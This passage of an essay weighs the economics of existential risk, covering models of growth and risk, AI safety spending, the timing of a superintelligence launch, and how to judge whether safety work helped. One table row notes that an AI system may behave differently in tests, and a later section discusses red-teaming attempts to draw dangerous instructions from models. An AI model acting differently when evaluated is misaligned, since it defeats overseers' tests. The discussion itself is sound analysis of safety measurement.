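where *k* is a constant and β is greater than α. In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society consumes everything it can, consumption and the hazard both double. If it consumes 71% of what it can, consumption still rises by 41% and the hazard stays the same. If it keeps consumption at the old level, the hazard halves.

A poor society chooses extra consumption over safety because its people need it badly and the future they are risking is not yet very comfortable. As a society gets richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so safety becomes more worthwhile. In the example, someone who consumes four times as much gets only an eighth of the benefit from an extra dollar. The hazard therefore rises with technology at first, then falls once the planner starts spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this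 an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. If extra consumption lost its value much more slowly, spending on safety would never catch up with the hazard, and a catastrophe would be certain.

The example begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard reaches 0.1% a year in 2024 and peaks around 2049. In this scenario, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making from 2024 onwards.

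Now suppose technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years. Humanity skips ten years of risk and reaches every later stage a decade sooner, which raises its chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. People at the time would still think the leap had made them less safe, because the hazard jumps from 0.1% to 0.12% a year. People who see faster growth coming also have a reason to be more careful beforehand, because they have a better future to protect.

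### Doubts about the curve

Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, in which risk grew with consumption. He argued that this may suit climate change, but that the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, rather than from consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model withstands his criticism. In that model, technology directly raises the hazard if *x* stays the same.

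This only partly answers the objection. With the values in their example, the hazard can also be written as *kC*²/*A*, so at a fixed level of consumption (*C*), better technology (*A*) always makes the world safer, because society can spend all the gains on safety. Someone who doubts that any sacrifice of consumption would control engineered pathogens should doubt that assumption too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend it by pointing out that without it, humanity could survive only if consumption fell to zero, so the speed of growth would make no difference.

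The model also gives a reason for the large fall in risk that Thorstad found unexplained, but the fall is slow. In the main example, the hazard eventually declines by 0.4% a year, so a thousandfold fall would take about 1,700 years, and over nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. In another version, with several independent safeguards, the hazard falls by 1% a year, so the same decline takes about 700 years. Anyone who expects the time of perils to end this century needs another reason, such as safe AI.

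### When faster growth raises the risk

The case for speed assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. It can fail if safety depends on treaties and institutions that improve at their own pace, however fast technology advances. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity then has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but a catastrophe is certain if technology grows with time to the power of 1.5.

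Good policy prevents this by becoming stricter as technology improves. The planner in the model doesn't have to care much about the distant future, and discounts it by 2% a year in the main example. But governments may do worse than this planner, and Shulman and Thornley think they already spend far too little on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer. They also say their argument is no reason to oppose regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

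Speed can also be dangerous in itself, because some risks come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If a society develops a technology twice as fast, the danger lasts half as long. The total risk therefore stays the same if the faster pace doubles the yearly risk. It doubles if the yearly risk quadruples, and falls by 29% if the yearly risk rises by 41%.

Policy can make speed less harmful when one safeguard covers several dangers. A wastewater monitoring system can detect leaks from two experiments as easily as from one, but two laboratories each need their own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates the savings from shared safeguards, so they draw no firm conclusion about risks of this kind.

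### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much the United States should spend on making it safe. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output of $85,000 per person.

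His formula for the share of output to spend, *s*, is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the extinction risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With the cautious values η = 0.01, δ = 1% and *V* = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

For a fuller estimate, Jones supposes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of the next decade. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. His main case gives no weight to future generations. The table shows how the best share of GDP to spend each year of the decade changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

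| Assumption | Share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
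| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share is highest when spending is moderately effective. If spending achieves little, people do better to keep the money, and if it is very effective, a smaller amount removes most of the removable risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

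These percentages look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The likely reason is that the calculation measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

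If the calculation counts all ten years, the main case no longer justifies any spending, because even the first dollar buys less than 50 cents' worth of safety. Counting one future generation raises the best share to about 2.5%. If the initial risk is 10%, the best share is again 15.8%, even counting only people alive today. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk from AI were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Very high spending could therefore still be right if the risk is larger than the 1% in his main case.

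The result depends just as much on the price of safety. With US GDP at about $29 trillion a year, Jones's assumptions imply that removing a basis point of risk costs more than $1 trillion. NunoSempere proposed rejecting anything above $3 billion per basis point. If the first basis point instead cost $1 billion and returns then fell along the same curve, the corrected formula would put optimal spending at about 0.1% of GDP, or $29 billion a year, for an initial risk of 1%. That is close to the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole package, although they allow only about $1 billion a year of it for AI.

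### What society spends now

Ord estimated that spending aimed specifically at existential risk came to about $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think people gave up much more than this for safety, because the figure leaves out both the income lost to regulation and the safety work that also serves ordinary purposes.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, compares spending with Jones's recommendations. The title claims a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a thousandfold. The post, written with the help of AI, puts 1% of US GDP at $290 billion and 8% at $1.5 trillion, although 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. A shortfall of more than a thousandfold from the lower recommendation would mean total spending below $290 million, but Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that in 2025.

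Even Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is far less than 1% of GDP (about $290 billion) or the $29 billion that the corrected formula recommends if safety is cheap. These spending figures leave out what AI companies spend on making their own systems safe. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The evidence supports spending more, but not a particular share of GDP.

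Private companies have too little reason to spend more on safety themselves, because a company that takes risks with AI endangers everyone, not just its owners. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research.

### What a year's delay gains and costs

A society can also seek safety by delaying a new technology. Delay reduces consumption, as a tax does, because people get the technology's benefits later. Whether it also lowers the risk depends on the kind of risk. A nuclear arsenal creates a state risk, which accumulates over time, while launching the first superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could create a transition risk, which comes only once. Waiting reduces a transition risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

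Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of extinction, and safety work lowers the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would then cut the risk from launching by 1 percentage point, or 100 basis points. It would also expose humanity to another year of other risks that a safe superintelligence might have ended. By Ord's estimates, existential risks other than AI add up to about 7.4% a century, or 8 basis points a year, so the first year of delay is clearly worthwhile. After about 25 years, the risk from launching would have fallen to 0.7%, and another year of delay would cut it by only about 7 basis points, slightly less than the 8 added by other risks.

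If superintelligence would not lower the other risks, waiting for it does not add to them, and the only loss is the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. How much that loss matters depends on how long humanity can expect to last. A year is a millionth of a million-year future, so losing a year's benefits is no worse than a hundredth of a basis point of extinction risk. If extinction risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect only about 500 more years, and losing a year's benefits would be as bad as up to 20 basis points of extinction risk.

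Ordinary economic growth would continue while a society delayed AI, so waiting would give up only some of the future gains. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends an earlier model in which Jones weighed faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction. Houlden finds that allowing for growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk from AI.

### Bostrom's models for people now alive

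Delay does much more harm if only people alive today count, because most of them will die within decades anyway. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching at once would then give them more years on average than never launching, if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

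Few people think the only choice is now or never, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch. Let *p* be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work lowers it. People die at a yearly rate of *m* before a successful launch and *n* after it. The best delay is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. (If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105.) Bostrom sets *m* at 1 in 40 and *n* at 1 in 1,400. The table gives some of his results.

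| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow progress on safety usually favours an immediate launch, because people would die during a delay that barely reduced the risk. Very fast progress also favours launching soon, because safety work removes nearly all the risk within a year or so. The best delay is longest between these extremes, when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. Most of the best delays are shorter than ten years.

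In Bostrom's model, discounting future years by 3% makes waiting more attractive because it reduces the value of a very long life. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from nothing to 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice in that case is again to launch at once. People who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

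### Giving weight to future generations

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, which largely determines his result, and says he might never complete his planned analysis of their interests. For people alive today, a 20% chance that everyone dies is as bad on average as the certain death of a fifth of them. But it is far worse for later generations, because extinction would be permanent, whereas survivors could rebuild.

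The same formula applies to a very long future if *m* is the yearly existential risk from causes other than AI and *n* is zero, meaning a successful launch ends those risks. The table assumes that launching today carries a 10% risk, which falls by a tenth each year.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Best delay | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (Ord's estimates for risks other than AI) | 25 years | 0.7% |
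| 0.2% | 16 years | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.4 years | 8.7% |
| 2.5% (ordinary deaths, counting only people alive today) | None | 10% |

The best delay is 25 years in the first row and zero in the last, although the risk from AI is the same. But concern for the future does not always favour a long wait. If rivalry between countries or dangerous weaker AI systems raised the other risks to 1% a year, as in the third row, the best delay would be little more than a year.

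Future generations do not have to count for much to make delay worthwhile. With Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, the first year of delay reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by an average of about 16 years. It also raises humanity's chance of survival by almost 1 percentage point. The delay is worthwhile if future generations would together live more than about 1,600 years for each person alive today. A population of 10 billion would reach that total in about 1,300 years.

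Part of the philosophical disagreement is between Bostrom's own works. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* showed that even a very long delay could be best if it lowered existential risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the case for delay to that essay and questions whether AI needs a different kind of analysis from other policy problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position he finds in Bostrom's new paper abhorrent. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says the interests of existing people may be one component of a more plausible moral view.

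A democratic government is unlikely to adopt either extreme. Voters would probably reject a policy with a 20% chance of extinction, but many would also object to waiting 25 years for treatments that could save them. Shulman and Thornley raise the same objection to basing government spending on the far future.

Spending more on safety research can shorten the wait. If it made the launch risk fall by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best delay in the first row would drop from 25 years to 15, and the remaining risk would drop from 0.7% to 0.3%.

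### When and how to pause

Bostrom expects a pause to help most just after developers become able to build superintelligence but before they put it to wide use, because researchers could then study the actual system and use its abilities to help make it safe. In one of his scenarios, developers reach this stage after five years, during which safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The best pause is about nine months if the risk was 20% at the start, and 16 months if it was 50%. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to summarise what is best in many of his scenarios, which is to reach this stage faster than planned and then pause for a while.

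Safety tests can improve on a fixed launch date, but only if the people in charge are willing to launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In the five-year scenario where nobody initially knows how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

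Real pauses can also go wrong. Development could move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Computer hardware could keep improving, so AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban could become permanent, or people who paused too early could refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom thinks a leading company would avoid many of these problems by pausing only until a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months long. An international agreement could last longer, but governments would have to check for cheating, and strict enforcement could become oppressive.

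The same comparison applies to the slowdown that AI developers discussed in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Suppose a launch would carry a 10% risk and an agreement delays it by six months. If safety work lowers the risk by 25% a year, the delay reduces it by 1.3 percentage points. At 5% a year, the reduction is only 0.25 points. Both reductions are larger than the 0.04 points of other existential risk that Ord's estimates imply for six months.

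The possibility that someone else launches first is more serious. If a launch by a less careful developer would carry a 20% risk, a 12% chance that the pause lets that developer go first would cancel the larger gain, and a 2.5% chance would cancel the smaller one.

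## Judging afterwards whether the work reduced risk

If AI developers slow down, foundations pay for safety research and ten years pass without a catastrophe, that outcome will be very weak evidence that the foundations' money helped.

### What survival can show

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief. To compare two hypotheses, multiply the odds between them by how much more likely the evidence is under one than under the other:

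odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence, if the first is true) / P(evidence, if the second is true).

Suppose a programme either worked, leaving a 1% risk of existential catastrophe over the decade, or failed, leaving a 2% risk. The chance of surviving the decade is 99% if it worked and 98% if it failed, so survival multiplies the odds that it worked by only about 1.01. A funder who thought success was 50% likely should now think it 50.25% likely. If the risks were 1% and 2% a year, the funder's estimate should rise to 52.5%. If the risks stayed at 1% and 2% a decade, it would take about 2,900 years of survival to reach 95% confidence that the programme had worked.

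A much better programme would hardly change this. If success eliminated a 20% risk, surviving the decade would raise the funder's confidence from 50% to 56%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence of failure, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

Survival is informative about risk only over a very long period. Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, which is good evidence that natural risks are low, but no safety programme has a record nearly that long.

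### Asteroids, where measurement works

NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to find large asteroids and check whether any was going to hit Earth. None of those it found was on course to do so, and the estimated risk of an impact fell sharply. According to the magazine Big Think, 93% of asteroids wider than 1 km have been found, as have more than 98% of those at least 10 km wide, the size that might cause extinction. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) gives a figure of over 95% for asteroids wider than 1 km.

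| Width of asteroid | Chance of impact per century, before the surveys | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10 km or more | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |

Astronomers can also determine whether a single object threatens Earth. According to *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), from the European Space Agency's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, radar measurements in March 2021 helped rule out the last possible impacts by the asteroid Apophis, including one in 2068.

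Most of the fall in the table, however, is a correction to the estimate, because the large asteroids were never going to hit Earth this century. The survey reduced the risk only through the chance that it would find a dangerous asteroid and people would then deflect it or prepare for the impact. Newberry uses a placeholder of 1 in 20 for the chance that a warning would avert the harm. On that assumption, the survey lowered the expected risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 km by 0.1 basis points (1 in 100,000), while the estimate fell by 1.9 basis points.

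Newberry values the programme by that smaller effect. An impact by an asteroid in this group might kill 1.9 billion people, so the survey saved an expected 19,000 lives. At a total cost of about $600 million, the programme spent $31,600 per life saved. Counting just the roughly $70 million spent by 2013, the figure would be $3,700, close to the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

Counting future generations gives a far lower figure of fourteen cents per life. Thorstad attributes this figure to *The case for strong longtermism* by Greaves and MacAskill (2021). The paper assumes that the survey cost $71 million, that an asteroid at least 10 km wide would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. On those assumptions, each $100 spent lowered extinction risk by about 5 in 10^16. The cost per life depends on how many people would live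 in the future if humanity avoided extinction.

| Expected future lives | Basis | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | Far below a cent |
| 10^18 | Their low estimate | 20 cents |
| 10^14 | Their restricted estimate, with everyone on Earth | $2,000 |
| 10^13 | 10 billion lives a century, 0.1% extinction risk per century | $20,000 |
| 4 × 10^10 | 10 billion lives a century, 20% extinction risk per century | $5 million |

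Fourteen cents corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^18 future lives. The last two rows use Thorstad's population figures, which allow for other ways humanity could end. So even here, astronomers have measured the chance of an impact but not the value of preventing one.

Arithmetic can also go wrong in the best-measured case. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad calculates a cost of about $7 per life from a different set of cautious assumptions. He assumes that an asteroid wider than 1 km hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, but seems to leave this out of the calculation. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life.

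Newberry's estimate for finishing the search has a similar problem, because it assumes that every warning averts the harm. Finding the remaining asteroids might cost $1.2 billion, which on that assumption would save lives at $75,000 each. If a warning has only a 1-in-20 chance of averting the harm, as Newberry assumes for past work, the cost is about $1.5 million per life.

### What other risks lack

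Several features of asteroids made the measurement possible, and most of the larger risks lack nearly all of them.

| Feature | Asteroids | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| A long record | Past impacts show how often each size arrives | Advanced AI and engineered pathogens are new |
| A population to count | Astronomers can estimate how many they have yet to find | Nobody knows how many secret laboratories or AI projects exist |
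| Predictable behaviour | Orbits follow known physics for decades | Wars and accidents depend on people's decisions |
| No reaction to being watched | An asteroid keeps its course | Attackers look for gaps, and an AI system may behave differently in tests |
| Few other influences | Almost nobody else affects the risk | Thousands of companies, officials and researchers do |

Nuclear weapons have some of these features. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot use the count to predict what a leader will do in a crisis. Even the risk from comets is harder to assess than the risk from asteroids. Comets may pose about as much risk as the asteroids astronomers have yet to find, but they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly see them.

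Thorstad calls cases like the asteroid survey "quite special" and warns against drawing conclusions from them about other long-term projects. Greaves and MacAskill think work on AI is also worth funding, but accept that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on its cost-effectiveness. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. That comes to a reduction of 0.1 basis points, the same as the survey's effect on smaller impacts, but both inputs to the AI estimate are judgements.

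### Outputs and near misses

When funders can't measure the risk, they can count what a programme produced, such as papers, trained researchers or new laws. These counts show that people did the work, but they can keep rising long after the work has stopped affecting the risk.

The asteroid catalogue, for example, grew from about 1,000 objects at the start of the century to 30,000 in 2022, according to UNIAN's *Вчені виявили 40 000 астероїдів, які можуть зіткнутися із Землею*, a Ukrainian news report. By December 2026 it had reached 43,227 (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, *Newsletter December 2026*, 2026). Astronomers had already found most of the large asteroids, so the newer discoveries are mainly smaller ones, which could devastate a region but not end humanity. The count is also a poor measure of danger. Todd (2026), in *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*, reports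 the 40,000th discovery, but ESA's list of objects with any known chance of impact has only 2,221 entries.

The share of large asteroids found is a better measure because it tracks the danger more closely. For human threats, even a share can be misleading, because people can look for gaps in a defence and asteroids can't. If companies check 90% of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, a terrorist can order from a company that doesn't check.

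Near misses are closer to the catastrophe itself. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. If similar alarms became rarer after a reform, that would be some evidence that it worked, but weak evidence because there are so few alarms. If a country had ten serious false alarms in one decade and five in the next, there would be about a 15% chance of a fall at least that large even if the underlying rate hadn't changed.

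Better reporting can also make a safer system look more dangerous. In October 2026, observers saw an asteroid only one or two metres wide pass 1,130 km above the Earth's surface, one of the closest passes on record. Astronomers record more such passes as telescopes improve, although space has not become more crowded. But governments may keep a nuclear near miss secret for decades. People can also read the same event in opposite ways. Petrov's decision shows that a safeguard held, but also that a great deal depended on one man.

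### Tests of safeguards

Engineers can test a safeguard without waiting for the disaster. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about 33 minutes. This was evidence that people can push an asteroid off course. But Dimorphos is 151 metres wide, and an asteroid 10 km wide has about 290,000 times the volume.

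*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) estimates that a $20 billion deflection system would cost $400 per life saved, counting 100 trillion future people. This figure relies on an earlier estimate that the system would halve the risk of an extinction-level impact. DART did not test whether a system could reduce the risk by that much.

Tests of AI safeguards have a different weakness, because attackers can adapt. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions from an AI system and all fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Attackers may also find a method that the testers missed and that works nearly every time.

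Some researchers now use such results in a quantitative model of the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and colleagues, describes a hypothetical AI developer that pays experts to break its safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers that much effort would deter, and how much harm this would prevent.

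Testers can measure the effort needed to break a safeguard, but they have to guess who would make that effort, so it is hard to judge how much the safeguard reduces risk. In the model of AI-assisted bioterrorism in which AI raises the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, the risk would fall to about 0.58% if safeguards made half of the attackers give up and all attackers were equally dangerous. But the least capable people would probably give up first. If that half accounted for only a tenth of the added risk, the total would still be about 0.92%.

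### Asking forecasters again

A funder can ask the same forecasters to estimate a risk before and after a programme. They may notice effects that no single indicator would capture, but their estimates will also reflect everything else that happened in between. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell after forecasters saw the results of a laboratory trial, although the trial had not made anyone safer.

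Good forecasters also allow for programmes they expect when they estimate a risk. Suppose a risk is 2% without a new law and 1% with it, and forecasters think the law has an 80% chance of passing. Their first estimate should be 1.2%. If the law passes, the estimate falls to 1%, a drop of 0.2 percentage points, which is only a fifth of the law's 1-point effect. If the law fails, the estimate rises to 2%, though nothing has become more dangerous.

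It helps to ask forecasters at the later date what the risk would have been without the programme. Their answers are still opinions, and those who have heard a lot about the programme may overestimate its effect. The funder can also ask beforehand for checkable predictions, such as how many companies will screen their orders by a given year if the grant goes ahead.

### Reviewing old grants

*2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021) reviewed 23 early grants from a fund that supports many AI safety projects. It judged that six had gone better than expected, five had gone as expected, three had gone less well than hoped, and three had been unsuccessful. It had too little information to judge the other six.

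Of the 17 grants with a verdict, 11 did at least as well as expected. That can help a fund choose between applicants, but the expectations may have been low, and somebody else might have paid for the successful projects anyway. A review of completed work also can't measure a good research paper's effect on risk in basis points.

Averages are a poor guide when a few grants do most of the good. If one grant in 50 is an outstanding success, a set of 23 has a 63% chance of containing none. A review of a fund's past grants could therefore easily be disappointing even if its strategy was excellent, and could make a poor strategy look brilliant because of one lucky grant. The review would be more useful if it also covered rejected applicants, since the fund could then see whether they did just as well.

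### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nearly all these substitutes depend on judgement at some point, so the track record of the people making those judgements matters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about both distant catastrophes and events in the next few years. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%.

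By 2025, FRI could score many of the short-run questions. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were clearly more accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI, including this one, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

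These results favour the experts on the speed of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence on whether 1% or 6% is the better estimate of extinction risk, because a person can foresee a capable system and still misjudge how dangerous it will be. FRI found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

A funder also cannot correct for past mistakes by raising every estimate of AI risk, because forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated what AI can do. Most experts in FRI's 2025 study of biological weapons thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, although one model already had. But in Active Site's trial, most forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work.

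### The 2014 advice, twelve years later

Ord's advice to build capacity first was a judgement about a whole field, and people have had more than a decade to assess it. In 2026, a curator on the EA Forum drew renewed attention to his article for the Global Priorities Project and opened a poll, asking whether the field should have put more into funding, influence, general skills and a larger, more cohesive community.

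One reader thought the decade had been "a pretty marked success", but that the field still lacked the talent and power its problems required and had repeatedly taken people and money away from the activities that made it grow. Another wanted to copy or help fund the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. A third said their answer mostly reflected a belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

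That last answer is more about when advanced AI is likely to arrive than about the results of the past decade. The voters are also an unusual group, because many of them joined the community as a result of someone's work to build it. The people an earlier research programme might have attracted instead are not there to vote.

The measurable results of capacity building depend on when someone measures them. The money behind effective altruism seemed to be growing by about 20% a year until FTX collapsed, which cut the growth rate to 6% or 7%. By late 2026 the rate would be far higher again if the total included the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away. But that fortune comes from building advanced AI, so anyone who counts it as a success of capacity building should also ask whether the same growth made the danger arrive sooner.

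Nobody can observe how the decade would have gone if the field had done more direct research instead. Ord also assumed a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. If it arrives in 2030, the field will have had ten years less than he expected to turn its capacity into direct work, and doing more research early will look like the better choice. His advice could still have been right given the evidence people had in 2014.
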